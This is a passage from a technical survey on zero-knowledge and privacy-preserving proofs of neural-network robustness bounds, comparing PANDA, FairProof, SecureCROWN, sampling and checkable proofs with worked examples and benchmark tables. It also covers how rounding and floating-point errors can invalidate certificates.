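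Public tables supply the values of the curve and its slope. An upper line requires six table values and six range checks, and a lower line requires the same number of each. For tanh and sigmoid, the slope is the same at z and −z, so z1 = −z2 and the prover can skip one of the slope comparisons. The table of slopes can take up a lot of memory, so Zhong and colleagues propose instead comparing a with the slopes of two short lines on either side of a point, which requires only the table of the curve. This method is guaranteed to work only where the curve bends one way throughout a small window around the point, so it can fail near zero.

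### What the verifier checks

CROWN's last step turns the linear bound into a number, which is 0.05 for the example network. The hospital proves this step the same way it proved the earlier matrix products, then uses a range check to show that the result is at least the claimed limit. The clinic learns that the bound is not negative, but doesn't learn its exact value.

Each of these small proofs is about committed numbers, and neighbouring steps share commitments. The hospital proves a range for z2 and uses the same committed pair of numbers to check the line. If each step had its own commitments, the hospital could satisfy every equation with unrelated numbers.

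PANDA's verifier works out from the architecture which proofs the certificate has to contain. A verifier that only tested the proofs in the file would accept an empty file, because nothing in it would fail. For the example network, the required proofs include the following.

| Proof | Values at radius 0.4 | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each neuron | z1 in [0.7, 2.3], z2 in [−0.3, 1.3] | Matrix arithmetic, lookups for the signs |
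| Lines around each ReLU | For z2, 0 at −0.3 and 1.3 at 1.3 | Arithmetic |
| Sign split | (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (0, −1) | Lookups |
| Coefficients after the activation | (1, −0.8125), constant −0.24375 | Matrix arithmetic |
| Coefficients after the weights | (0.1875, 1.8125), constant −0.24375 | Matrix arithmetic |
| Lowest value in the box | 0.05 | Matrix arithmetic, lookups for the signs |
| Claim | 0.05 ≥ 0 | Range check |
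| Rounding after multiplications | A remainder within its limits | Arithmetic and range checks |

The verifier rejects the certificate if an item is missing, duplicated, malformed or attached to the wrong place, or if the file contains anything extra. Without the check of the line for z2, for example, the hospital could use 0 as the upper line and claim a margin of at least 0.7, when the true minimum is 0.2. Submitting the check for z1 twice would restore the correct number of proofs, but the verifier matches each proof to a particular item and would detect the duplicate. This matching makes the certificate structurally complete for the architecture, provided that the list covers every step of the bound.

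### How PANDA performed

Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks for recognizing MNIST digits, for sorting medical queries into high and low risk, for distinguishing human-written from robot-written text, and for choosing safe actions for a lunar robot. They ran 100 tests per model, except on a tiny network used to compare PANDA with an earlier system, FairProof. For MNIST, they excluded images that the model misclassified. Each job had one processor core and up to 72 gigabytes of memory. They ran CROWN first and attempted a proof only when CROWN certified the claim, so the times below are averages over those claims.

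| Model | Layers × width | Activation | Claims proved | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | 2 × 20 | ReLU | 97 | 22.8 s | 0.97 s | 3 MB |
| MNIST, largest | 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 100 | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| MNIST, largest | 4 × 1,024 | Sigmoid | 97 | 327 s | 14.1 s | 31 MB |
| MNIST, largest | 4 × 1,024 | Tanh | 99 | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |
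| Medical queries | 2 × 128 | ReLU | 54 | 23.0 s | 0.81 s | 3 MB |
| Human or robot text | 2 × 128 | ReLU | 3 | 20.3 s | 0.78 s | 3 MB |
| Lunar robot | 3 × 64 | ReLU | 18 | 36.6 s | 1.46 s | 5 MB |

The largest networks have 2.9 million parameters. This figure matches three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and an output layer with ten scores, so the layer count appears to include the output layer.

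At first, proving time grows much more slowly than the network, because even a toy network requires a fixed amount of cryptographic work. A 2 × 1,024 network has about 51 times as many parameters as the smallest one, but its proof took 41.7 seconds, less than twice as long. Depth increases proving time more than width does, because CROWN repeats its backward calculation for every layer. With ReLU activation and a width of 1,024, proving took 41.7 seconds for two layers, 102 for three and 226 for four.

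Lookups took up most of the proving time in a breakdown of five proofs per model, with 97% on a 3 × 20 ReLU network and 62% on a 3 × 1,024 one. On the larger network, commitments took another 15%, matrix products took 8%, and most of the rest went to non-cryptographic work such as running CROWN. A faster lookup argument would therefore help the hospital more than a faster way to prove matrix products, at least for networks of this size.

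The lookups are also why curved activations take longer to prove. Sigmoid and tanh networks took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as ReLU networks of the same shape. The ratio was highest for the narrow networks and lowest for the largest ones, where the rest of the calculation takes a larger share of the time.

On the largest ReLU network, the clinic needs 9.6 seconds to check the proof, while CROWN itself takes 0.44 seconds. Running CROWN would therefore be faster, but the clinic would need the weights, which the hospital keeps secret. Generating each proof takes the hospital about 500 times as long as running CROWN. Certifying 1,000 inputs on a single core would take almost 63 hours, though the hospital could spread the work over many cores.

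PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified, so the number of claims proved depends mainly on CROWN. This is encouraging for the proof system but less so for the customer, because CROWN left many claims uncertified. The medical model, which is close to the hospital's example, received certificates for 54 of 100 inputs. The text detector received certificates for three of 100, and its other 97 claims remain undecided.

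The high success rates on MNIST are hard to interpret without the radii, because almost any network passes at a small enough radius. Zhong and colleagues don't report the radii with these results and refer readers to their code for the evaluation parameters. The CROWN experiments allow a rough estimate, since Zhang and colleagues certified an average radius of about 0.01 on a four-layer MNIST network of the same width. If all 100 images pass at one radius, that radius cannot exceed the average of the largest radii CROWN could certify for them. The radius for PANDA's largest ReLU network was therefore probably no more than about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels out of 255, if the images and rival classes in the two experiments were comparable.

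### What the tested code reveals

The times come from the released code, which is not zero-knowledge. In the sum-check example, the clinic would see the polynomial from step 2 and the opened values, all of which depend directly on the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the zero-knowledge variants would increase the proving time by only a small constant factor, but they did not measure this. If the factor were two, a proof for the largest ReLU network would take about seven and a half minutes per input.

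PANDA also discloses the architecture, which the verifier needs to work out the list of required proofs. Hiding the architecture, as Guo and colleagues do for proofs of inference, would also require proving that the hidden list of steps is correct for the committed graph.

An accepted certificate also proves the constraints only for rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues say they have not proved that these constraints guarantee the rounded network's robustness, so concluding from an accepted proof that the model is robust still relies partly on their tests.

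## Other ways to prove or check a robustness bound

PANDA suits an owner who keeps the weights secret, can publish the tested input, and wants anyone to be able to check the proof. Other methods may fit better if the network is tiny, the input is private, a statistical claim is enough, or the weights are public.

### Walking through the linear regions

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, set out to let a lender prove that it treats similar applicants alike, whatever their gender or other sensitive features. Their definition of fairness at one applicant x* is

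f(x) = f(x*) for every x whose non-sensitive features lie within ε of those of x*.

Distance here means straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), excluding sensitive features. The certificate is the number ε.

This reduces to local robustness, because fixing the sensitive features at one combination of values leaves a robustness claim about the other features. The lender calculates a radius for each combination and reports the smallest. If gender is the only sensitive feature, radii of 0.8 for women and 0.3 for men give a certificate of 0.3. Three sensitive features with two, five and two possible values would require 20 calculations.

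Besides the smallest radius, a verifier has to check that the applicant would get the same decision under every combination of sensitive features. Suppose the lender approves every man and refuses every woman. Once gender is fixed, no change to the other features alters the decision, so both radii are unlimited despite the discrimination. The algorithms printed in *FairProof* prove the applicant's actual decision and the smallest radius, but they don't list a comparison of decisions across combinations. A plain robustness certificate has no sensitive features, so it doesn't need this check.

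To find each radius, FairProof adapts GeoCert, an exact algorithm for ReLU networks. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs defines a region of the input space, and within a region every score is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The regions have flat walls, called facets. GeoCert starts in the region that contains the input and keeps crossing the nearest wall until it reaches one where two classes tie. In the example network at x0 = (1, 0.5), it works as follows:

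1. Both ReLUs are active at x0, and the margin is 2·x2. The region has two walls. The second ReLU switches off at x1 = x2, which is 0.354 away, and the classes tie at x2 = 0, which is 0.5 away.
2. The nearer wall is x1 = x2. The classes don't tie there, since the scores at (0.75, 0.75) are 1.5 and 0. GeoCert crosses this wall and adds the new region's other wall, x1 + x2 = 0, to its list.
3. The nearest wall left on the list is x2 = 0. The classes tie there, so GeoCert stops and reports a radius of 0.5.

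Proving the exact distance from the input to a wall takes a lot of computation because the wall may end before it reaches the point where its surface would be closest to the input. FairProof instead uses the distance to the infinite flat surface that contains the wall, which a short formula gives. For example, the wall from step 2 ends at the origin, 1.118 from x0, but the line containing it passes within 1.061 of x0. Since the surface is never farther from the input than the wall is, this shortcut can make the certified radius too small but never too large.

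The radius of 0.5 is for a disc, while CROWN certified a square that extends just under 0.417 from x0 in each coordinate. The square's corners are 0.59 from x0, so neither shape contains the other. The difference grows with the number of inputs. For an image of 784 pixels, a straight-line radius of 0.28 guarantees only a box in which each pixel can change by at most 0.01, because √784 = 28.

### What FairProof proves, and when

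Before deployment, the lender commits to the weights and computes one point inside every region and one on every wall. With these points it can prove some facts offline, such as how a region and its weighted sums follow from the committed weights. For each applicant, it then proves online that:

- the starting region contains the applicant's data and comes from the committed network;
- the distances to the walls are correct;
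- each new region shares the crossed wall with the previous one, and exactly one ReLU differs between them;
- the classes tie at the last wall but at none of the earlier ones;
- each wall it chose was the nearest one left on the list.

Without the last of these proofs, a lender with the example network could skip the wall at x2 = 0 and claim a radius of 1.061. The lender also proves the decision and the minimum over the sensitive features. The proofs show how many walls the walk reached, which reveals a little about the model. Yadav and colleagues treated the commitment as a solved problem and did not implement it.

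The tested networks had two hidden layers, and the largest had eight neurons in one and two in the other. Online proving took between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes on average, and offline proving added between 0.7 and 3.6 minutes. The number of walls affected proving time more than the number of neurons. Two networks for German credit data each had six hidden neurons, but one reached 13 walls on average and took 1.2 minutes online, while the other reached 40 and took 4.9 minutes.

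Yadav and colleagues also checked that the certificate distinguishes fair models from unfair ones. They trained one set of models with strong regularization and another without it. Regularization discourages large weights, and earlier work had linked it to fairness. On an income dataset, the average radius was 20.26 with regularization and 0.51 without. However, the features were scaled to a standard deviation of 1, so with 100 features two random people would typically be about 14 apart. A radius of 20 would then cover most of the population, and the model would give nearly everyone the same answer. A customer therefore needs to see the model's accuracy too, as with robustness.

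### FairProof and PANDA on the same network

A network with h ReLUs can have up to 2^h regions. The walk visits only a few of them, but FairProof's preparation covers them all, which is why the computation can grow exponentially with h. The walk can also become very long on a large network.

Zhong and colleagues ran FairProof and PANDA on one input of the income network, which has two hidden layers of eight and two neurons. The code for FairProof's offline phase was never released, so they wrote their own and checked it against the released example.

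| | FairProof | PANDA |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 66.0 s (9.2 offline, 56.8 online) | 34.89 s |
| Checking time | 0.02 s | 1.21 s |
| Proof size | 19.1 KB | 4 MB |

PANDA's lead in proving time is uncertain because it was measured on a single input, with code that lacks the zero-knowledge property. If adding that property doubled PANDA's time, the lead would disappear. But the input was probably easy for FairProof, whose proofs grow with the number of walls. Yadav and colleagues report an average proof size of about 181 KB for a network of this shape, over nine times the size of FairProof's proof for this input. PANDA does the same amount of work for every input.

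The result is much clearer on larger networks. On the smallest MNIST network, FairProof's offline phase took 1,908 seconds. The online phase then failed on all five inputs, running for over an hour on four and exceeding 512 gigabytes of memory on the fifth. PANDA needs 23 seconds per proof on this network. The parameter counts suggest that the network has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons. That would give it about a million possible regions, and the offline phase would have spent roughly 1.8 milliseconds on each. At that speed, a network with 40 ReLUs could take over 60 years. Zhong and colleagues stopped the offline phase for the next network after 12 hours.

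FairProof is therefore an option only for very small ReLU networks, where its tiny proofs and exact walk are advantages. FairZK scales better, but it proves a claim about fairness across a whole population and gives no radius for an individual applicant.

### Calculating the bound together

PANDA makes the tested input public, but a clinic may want a bound for a real patient whose record it cannot show even to the hospital. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, which lets the clinic and hospital calculate a CROWN-style bound together. It uses two-party computation, a family of methods that let two parties calculate with their secret data while learning only the agreed result.

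Each party splits each of its secret numbers into two random-looking shares that add up to it, in arithmetic that wraps around. If the arithmetic wraps at 100, the hospital can split a weight of 7 into 83 and 24, because 83 + 24 is 107, which wraps around to 7. It keeps 83 and sends 24 to the clinic, which learns nothing about the weight, since 24 could be a share of any weight. The clinic splits the patient's record, the radius and the two classes to compare in the same way. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares of them.

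Multiplication needs some help from a dealer, who gives the parties shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 7 and y = 5, and the dealer chose a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12. The parties reveal x − a = 4 and y − b = 1 to each other. These differences disclose nothing about x and y because nobody but the dealer knows a and b. The product is then

xy = c + 1·a + 4·b + 4·1 = 12 + 3 + 16 + 4 = 35,

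and each party can work out its share of the right-hand side alone. The dealer never sees the weights or the record, but must not collude with either party. Song and colleagues suggest using trusted hardware as the dealer, or replacing it with another protocol between the two parties.

### Removing the branches

CROWN treats a ReLU differently depending on the signs of its range, l to u. The parties cannot simply look at the signs and pick a case, because the signs depend on secret data. Song and colleagues therefore replace the cases with arithmetic that is the same for every neuron. A formula for the slope of the upper line shows how this can work:

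slope = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)) / (u − l)

This gives 1 if the range is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and u/(u − l) otherwise, as CROWN requires. For the second ReLU of the example network at radius 0.4, it gives (1.3 − 0)/1.6 = 0.8125.

The formula still contains ReLUs, which compare a number with zero. SecureCROWN makes these comparisons with *function secret sharing*. The dealer splits the comparison into two keys, and each party applies its key to the number hidden by a random mask. The two results are shares of the answer, so neither party learns the number or the outcome.

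Division is also awkward, so SecureCROWN refines its reciprocals with the Newton–Raphson method, which needs only multiplication and subtraction. To find 1/d, it repeatedly replaces a guess y with y·(2 − d·y). For d = 1.6 and a first guess of 0.6, the next guesses are 0.624 and 0.624998, close to the true value of 0.625. This precision matters because the backward calculation amplifies small errors. If an error turned a slightly negative bound positive, SecureCROWN would certify a claim that CROWN cannot support.

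SecureCROWN gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which saves work because both bounds can use one set of coefficients. Fast-Lin also uses parallel lines, and its certified radii were smaller than CROWN's in the comparison described earlier. The protocol supports only fully connected ReLU networks. Song and colleagues report that it matches the same calculation without cryptography and takes between 0.1 and 200 seconds, depending on the model's size and whether the parties communicate over a local network or a slower long-distance one.

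### What the clinic gives up for privacy

SecureCROWN assumes that both parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn more from the messages they receive. In the last step, the hospital sends its share of the bound and the clinic adds its own. At radius 0.6, CROWN's bound for the example network is −0.55. If the hospital adds 1 to its share before sending it, the clinic calculates 0.45 and concludes that the model is robust. The hospital could also enter the weights of a different model, because the protocol doesn't tie the shares to a public commitment.

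The clinic also cannot prove its result to a third party, such as a regulator, who would see only random-looking numbers in the messages and would have to trust both parties to have produced them honestly. Song and colleagues cite several protocols that protect against cheating in ordinary inference. Running one on committed weights would solve much of this problem, but would probably take more computing resources.

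SecureCROWN also poses a risk to the hospital because it gives the clinic the exact value of the bound, while PANDA shows only that the bound meets the claimed limit. The clinic chooses the input and the radius in secret, and at a very small radius the bound almost equals the model's margin. A clinic that made thousands of queries could collect precise margins and use them to train an imitation of the model. The security guarantee covers everything except what the result reveals, so the hospital should limit the number of queries.

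### Testing random points

In *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness*, an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, Han (2025) uses tests at random points instead of calculating a bound. The owner runs the secret network at each point and proves the run in zero knowledge. The randomness is verifiable, so others can check that the owner didn't pick the points. In Han's experiments on synthetic networks, the system distinguished fair models from unfair ones.

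This method estimates a failure rate. If a fraction p of the box changes the prediction, the chance that n independent random points all miss that part is

(1 − p)^n.

If all 1,000 points keep the predicted class, the owner can say with 95% confidence that p is below 0.3%. But robustness requires p to be zero, and no finite sample can establish that. At radius 0.501, the example network fails only where x2 is negative, a strip covering about 0.1% of the square. A test with 1,000 random points would miss this strip 37% of the time.

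The problem is much worse for images. Suppose a prediction flips only when each of 20 particular pixels is in the top tenth of its permitted range. A random point has a 10^−20 chance of meeting this condition, so no feasible random test would find the failure, but an attacker who knows the weights can set those 20 pixels directly. A failure rate is useful when the changes are random, like sensor noise, and the test samples from the same kind of noise.

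The owner must also not be able to retry until the test passes. If the points came only from a hash of the commitment, the owner could get new points by changing the commitment's random string. With a 37% chance of passing each time, the example network would need about three attempts on average. The points should also depend on a number the owner could not know when committing, such as one the clinic supplies afterwards.

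Sampling can be slow. At the speed South and colleagues reached on their small image network, proving 1,000 points would take about 52 minutes. PANDA certified the whole box for a network of similar size in 23 seconds, although on a different machine. Sampling makes more sense for networks that are too large or too unusual in design for any certified bound, as long as a proof of inference is still feasible.

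### When the weights are public

If the owner publishes the weights, the commitment only has to identify the model. An ordinary hash of the exported file is enough, and customers can compare it with the hash of the file they download. They can also test private inputs on their own computers without sharing them.

Public weights also let customers use the strongest certification methods. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much better results than standard bound propagation on models with up to 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. PANDA's largest network has slightly more parameters but only about 3,000 hidden neurons.

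The customer may still not want to rely on the certification program, since these programs have bugs, and rerunning a complete method can take hours. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof that a separate program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works in Marabou, a complete verifier. Marabou searches for an input in the box that produces an unwanted output. If it finds one, anybody can check it by running the network on that input. If there is none, Marabou produces a tree that records how it split the problem into cases and why each case is impossible.

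For the example network at radius 0.45, the tree needs only the split on z2 that branch and bound used, and the margin is positive in both cases. A checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover the whole box and that the arithmetic in each is correct. It doesn't need the verifier's method for choosing the split, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

The tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Producing proofs also slows the verifier, since some of its shortcuts don't support them. Zhong and colleagues cite another paper on generating and checking such proofs, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer at NeurIPS 2025.

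Elboher and colleagues propose shrinking the network before proving anything about it. Suppose two neurons both have outputs between 0.7 and 0.8 for every input in the box, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their combined contribution lies between 2·0.7 − 0.8 = 0.6 and 2·0.8 − 0.7 = 0.9. The method deletes both neurons and adds the interval [0.6, 0.9] to the next-layer neuron's bias. The smaller network's possible outputs then include every output of the original.

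The complete proof combines a proof that the smaller network is robust with a proof that it covers the original network's behaviour. If the smaller network has a counterexample that doesn't work on the original, the method restores some detail and tries again. It generates proofs only after a faster check succeeds. Elboher and colleagues expect the method to make proofs much smaller, but they describe it as work in progress and have not yet measured the reduction.

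### Choosing a method

An owner who can publish the weights should do so, because every other option is slower, weaker or harder to check. If the weights must stay secret, the choice depends mainly on who has to be convinced. A regulator who may want to check the result next year needs a public proof, which rules out SecureCROWN. A clinic that trusts the hospital to follow the protocol, but cannot share its patients' records, cannot use PANDA on them. Azkaban is an alternative to PANDA if the proof also has to account for rounding.

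| Method | Who sees the weights | Who sees the tested input | Who can check the result | Activations | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDA | Owner only, but the released code does not yet hide them | Everyone | Anyone | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Up to 2.9 million parameters |
| FairProof | Owner only | Owner and anyone who checks | Anyone | ReLU | Up to 10 hidden neurons |
| SecureCROWN | Owner only | Customer only | The customer, if the owner follows the protocol | ReLU | Fully connected networks, 0.1 to 200 s |
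| Random points (Han) | Owner only | Anyone who checks | Anyone, but only as a failure rate | Any that the proof of inference supports | Synthetic networks |
| Public weights, rerun | Everyone | Whoever runs the program | Anyone with enough computing power | Depends on the program | Up to 65,000 neurons (Chiu and colleagues) |
| Public weights, checkable proof | Everyone | Anyone who checks | Anyone with a proof checker | ReLU in Marabou | Small networks, because proofs can grow exponentially |

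## When the proved model differs from the deployed one through rounding

A PANDA certificate concerns whole numbers, but the model that answers the clinic's queries most likely calculates in floating-point numbers, the usual computer format for decimals. CROWN's theory covers neither, because it assumes real numbers and exact arithmetic. The hospital is therefore dealing with three networks:

- The *real-valued network* has the trained weights and never rounds. It exists only on paper, and the definitions of margin and local robustness refer to it.
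- The *integer network* has the same weights after scaling and rounding to whole numbers. The hospital commits to these integers when it wants to prove something.
- The *floating-point network* runs in service. It rounds every intermediate result, to about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format.

The three networks usually predict the same class, and their scores differ only slightly. But a certified bound has to hold for the worst input in the box, where the margin may be so small that a slight difference in scores changes the predicted class. A certificate for one network carries over to another only if someone has also bounded the difference between their scores.

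### Scaling factors and remainders

Zhong and colleagues store a real number x as an integer q with a scaling factor S, chosen so that q is close to S·x. In most of their tests the integers have 14 binary digits, which allows 16,384 different values. The prover rescales after multiplications, as in the earlier example 2,430 = 100 · 24 + 30, and before adding numbers with different scaling factors. In general, to go from S_x to S_z, it computes

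q_z = S_z·q_x / S_x, rounded down,

and proves that

S_z·q_x = S_x·q_z + r, with 0 ≤ r < S_x.

In the example network at radius 0.45, the second ReLU's input z2 ranges from −0.4 to 1.4, and CROWN's upper line has slope 0.778 and intercept 0.311. With a scaling factor of 1,000, the hospital stores these as 778 and 311. Suppose it now switches to a factor of 16, which is far too coarse for real use but makes the errors easy to see:

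16 · 778 = 12,448 = 1,000 · 12 + 448

16 · 311 = 4,976 = 1,000 · 4 + 976

Both remainders are between 0 and 999, so the hospital can prove that it followed the rounding rule. The slope is now 12/16 = 0.75 and the intercept is 4/16 = 0.25.

### An upper line that is too low

The rounded line no longer stays above the ReLU:

at z2 = −0.4: 0.75 · (−0.4) + 0.25 = −0.05, but ReLU(−0.4) = 0

at z2 = 1.4: 0.75 · 1.4 + 0.25 = 1.3, but ReLU(1.4) = 1.4

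The remainders show only that the hospital rounded down, which can put an upper line below the true score. Suppose the hospital claims that the high-risk score never exceeds 1.35 in this box. According to the rounded line, the score is at most 1.3, so the claim appears to hold, but a patient at (1.45, 0.05) gets a score of 1.4.

PANDA's proof compares the line with the ReLU at both ends of the range. An exact comparison would expose this error, but the proof compares rounded numbers. If the hospital rounds to the nearest sixteenth, the line has slope 12/16 and intercept 5/16. At 1.4 it reaches 1.3625, which is still too low. Both 1.3625 and 1.4 round to 22/16, so a comparison of the rounded values would accept the line.

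### Rounding outward

The remedy is to round every upper limit up and every lower limit down. For a line, the hospital should fix the slope and then choose the smallest intercept that keeps the line on or above the ReLU at both ends. With a slope of 12/16, the intercept has to be 6/16, which puts the line at 0.075 on the left and 1.425 on the right. Rounding the slope and intercept up separately would give 13/16 and 5/16. The line would then be at −0.0125 at the left end, below the ReLU, because a steeper line is lower to the left of zero.

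Proving that a number was rounded up takes no more work than proving it was rounded down. The hospital subtracts the remainder instead of adding it, as in 4,976 = 1,000 · 5 − 24, and checks the same limits.

Rounding the line outward to sixteenths loosens the bound. At radius 0.45, CROWN's lower bound on the margin falls from −0.1 to −0.15, and neither value certifies the claim. At radius 0.4, the exact slope is already 13/16, so only the intercept has to rise, from 0.24375 to 0.25. The bound falls from 0.05 to about 0.044, so the hospital keeps its certificate. The largest radius the hospital can certify falls from about 0.417 to about 0.404.

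With a scaling factor of 16,384, each rounding step is only about 0.00006, but the errors can add up across a layer. If a layer has 1,024 neurons, and every intercept is one step too low and counts fully towards the result, the final bound is off by 1,024/16,384 = 0.0625. This is more than the 0.05 margin that CROWN certified at radius 0.4. Rounding errors in every neuron's range and in the coefficients from every backward step must also be accounted for, since later layers can magnify them.

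### What PANDA's tests show

Zhong and colleagues round both upper and lower bounds down whenever they rescale. They measure the effect as *drift*, the percentage difference between PANDA's bounds and those from ordinary CROWN.

| Network | Activation | Binary digits | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | ReLU | 14 | 0.03% |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | Sigmoid | 14 | 1.66% |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | Tanh | 14 | 1.83% |
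| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | ReLU | 14 | −0.01% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | Sigmoid | 14 | 2.48% |
| MNIST, 4 × 1,024 | Tanh | 14 | 6.33% |
| Medical queries, 2 × 128 | ReLU | 14 | −0.05% |
| FairProof's income network | ReLU | 8 | −12.60% |

Drift is tiny for the ReLU networks with 14 binary digits. It is larger for sigmoid and tanh, whose lookup tables list the curve only at separate points, and it grows with network depth. The income network's drift exceeds the single-digit percentages that Zhong and colleagues give as the limit. They tested this network on one input, with only 8 binary digits, or 256 values. More digits reduce the drift, but each extra digit doubles the size of a table that lists every value.

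PANDA proved every claim that CROWN had certified, so no certificates were lost to rounding. A more dangerous error would be a certificate that exists only because of rounding. The tests could not reveal one because PANDA was not run on the claims that CROWN left uncertified, including 225 of 300 on the models for medical queries, text detection and the lunar robot. Running the rounded calculation on those claims would show whether any pass only because of rounding, and it would take little computation because it needs no proofs.

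A small percentage drift on certified claims doesn't show that the rounding error is harmless either. An error of 0.06 is 6% of a bound of 1, but the same error turns a bound of −0.02 into 0.04. Zhong and colleagues also don't say whether a positive drift means a higher or a lower bound, so the signs in the table don't show for which networks the error was in the unsafe direction.

Zhong and colleagues have not proved that the rounded constraints imply robustness even for the integer network, so strictly speaking, a PANDA certificate does not guarantee that any of the three networks is robust. It is good evidence of robustness for a ReLU network whose bound is well above zero, and weaker evidence for a deep tanh network whose bound barely passes.

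Rounding also reduces the precision of proofs of inference. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a system designed to make these proofs more precise. Greater precision can bring the proved network closer to the deployed one, but a bound must still allow for error, for example by rounding outward.

### Azkaban and provable limits on rounding error

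Azkaban (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a zero-knowledge version of DeepZ's zonotope calculation. Azkaban adds an interval analysis of fixed-point numbers (integers with a scaling factor), which guarantees that rounding does not make the result unsound.

An interval analysis of this kind keeps track of how far each stored number can be from its exact value. In the example with sixteenths, the hospital rounded down to a slope of 12 and an intercept of 4. The exact slope is therefore between 12/16 and 13/16, and the exact intercept is between 4/16 and 5/16. At z2 = 1.4, the exact line is somewhere between

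0.75 · 1.4 + 0.25 = 1.3 and 0.8125 · 1.4 + 0.3125 = 1.45.

A sound calculation uses 1.45 as the upper limit, which is above the ReLU's 1.4. This makes the bound 0.05 looser, but the rounding step can no longer cause the hospital to certify a false claim.

Zonotopes can include rounding errors directly, because an error of limited size can be one more noise symbol. If the hospital rounds z2 to the nearest sixteenth, the error is at most 1/32, so at radius 0.4 it can write

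z2 = 0.5 + 0.4·e1 − 0.4·e2 + e4/32.

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states that such a calculation is sound if, after each operation, the new shape contains every output that the operation can produce from points in the old shape. The added term meets this condition for the rounding step.

Zhong and colleagues give no figures for their claim that PANDA is faster and produces smaller proofs. They suggest that PANDA could adopt Azkaban's interval analysis. Until it does, a hospital that needs a provable allowance for rounding has a reason to accept Azkaban's slower proofs. In describing Azkaban, they don't say whether its guarantee covers a deployed floating-point network, so a customer would still need to ask.

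### When floating-point arithmetic breaks a certificate

A bound that is correct for the real-valued network can be false for the floating-point one. In the 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Suppose the hospital's network adds 16,777,216 to x2 in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, so the margin at radius 0.4 is still at least 0.05. But in 32-bit arithmetic, adding any number between 0.1 and 0.9 to 16,777,216 rounds to 16,777,216, and the subtraction then gives zero. Both scores equal x1, so the margin is 0 for every input in the box.

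A trained network is unlikely to contain such a step by accident, but an owner could insert one to get a flattering certificate. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin et al.) showed that floating-point rounding can invalidate robustness certificates.

Certification programs can allow for rounding, as DeepZ does by widening its ranges. The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich describes its verification toolkit, ERAN, as sound under floating-point arithmetic, except for two methods, RefineZono and RefinePoly, which rely on an optimization solver that this guarantee does not cover. A customer therefore needs to know both the toolkit and the method that produced a certificate.

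Tobler and colleagues found that rounding can also cause errors in the certifier itself. They examined a program by Leino and colleagues that uses Lipschitz bounds to certify individual outputs. For models with tiny weights, rounding made the program calculate a Lipschitz bound of 0, as if no change to the input could affect the output. This can happen when a program squares the weights, because the square of 10^−30 is too small for the 32-bit format and becomes 0. If the next layer multiplies by 10^30, it cancels out the tiny weights, so the real network is still just as sensitive to its input.

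The same program also had two ordinary bugs. One made the Lipschitz bounds far too small for models with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST model without any robustness training, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. These changes cancel out with ReLU, so the model behaved as before. The program then reported that the model classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at a straight-line radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. The other bug made the program certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though a tie is the least robust result possible.

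### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

The replacement that Tobler and colleagues wrote in Dafny calculates a Lipschitz bound L for each pair of classes. An output passes at radius ε if the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε·L for that pair.

To find L, the program multiplies the limits for each layer, as the simple Lipschitz bound does, but measures changes by straight-line distance. The limit for the last layer is the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights. In the example network, the weighted sums can stretch a change by a factor of √2, and subtracting one score from the other contributes another factor of √2, so L = 2. The margin at x0 is 1, so the network is robust at every straight-line radius below 0.5. FairProof's walk also gives 0.5, which is the exact answer.

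No fraction equals √2, so the program has to use an upper bound for it. With 1.415, for example, L becomes about 2.002 and the certified radius falls to just over 0.499. The rest of the arithmetic uses exact fractions, which need no rounding. This is practical in an ordinary program, but the numbers get longer with each multiplication. For example, 0.778 · 0.311 is 0.241958, which has twice as many decimal places as either factor. A system like PANDA needs short numbers for its lookup tables.

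The machine-checked proof covers the code for both the Lipschitz bounds and the final check, for fully connected ReLU networks and straight-line distance. It rules out all three flaws in the earlier program. However, the guarantee applies to the network in exact arithmetic and assumes that the certifier receives that network's exact scores for some input. Scores from a floating-point service generally don't meet this assumption, and Tobler and colleagues acknowledge that some floating-point issues remain outside the certifier.

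### Does the certificate carry over?

A clinic or its auditor can work through the following checks before relying on a certificate for the model in service.

1. *Identify the proved numbers.* If the commitment covers integers, the hospital should state the scaling factors and the rounding rule, and an auditor with access to the weights should repeat the conversion.
2. *Look for a proof that rounding is safe.* Every range, line and coefficient needs outward rounding or a provable error limit. Tests in which rounded and exact bounds mostly agree are weaker evidence.
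3. *Compare the margin with the possible error.* If each deployed score can differ from the proved one by at most d, the deployed margin can be lower by up to 2d. A certified margin of 0.044 survives d = 0.01 but not d = 0.03. With PANDA, the hospital should therefore claim a margin greater than 2d instead of a margin of at least 0.
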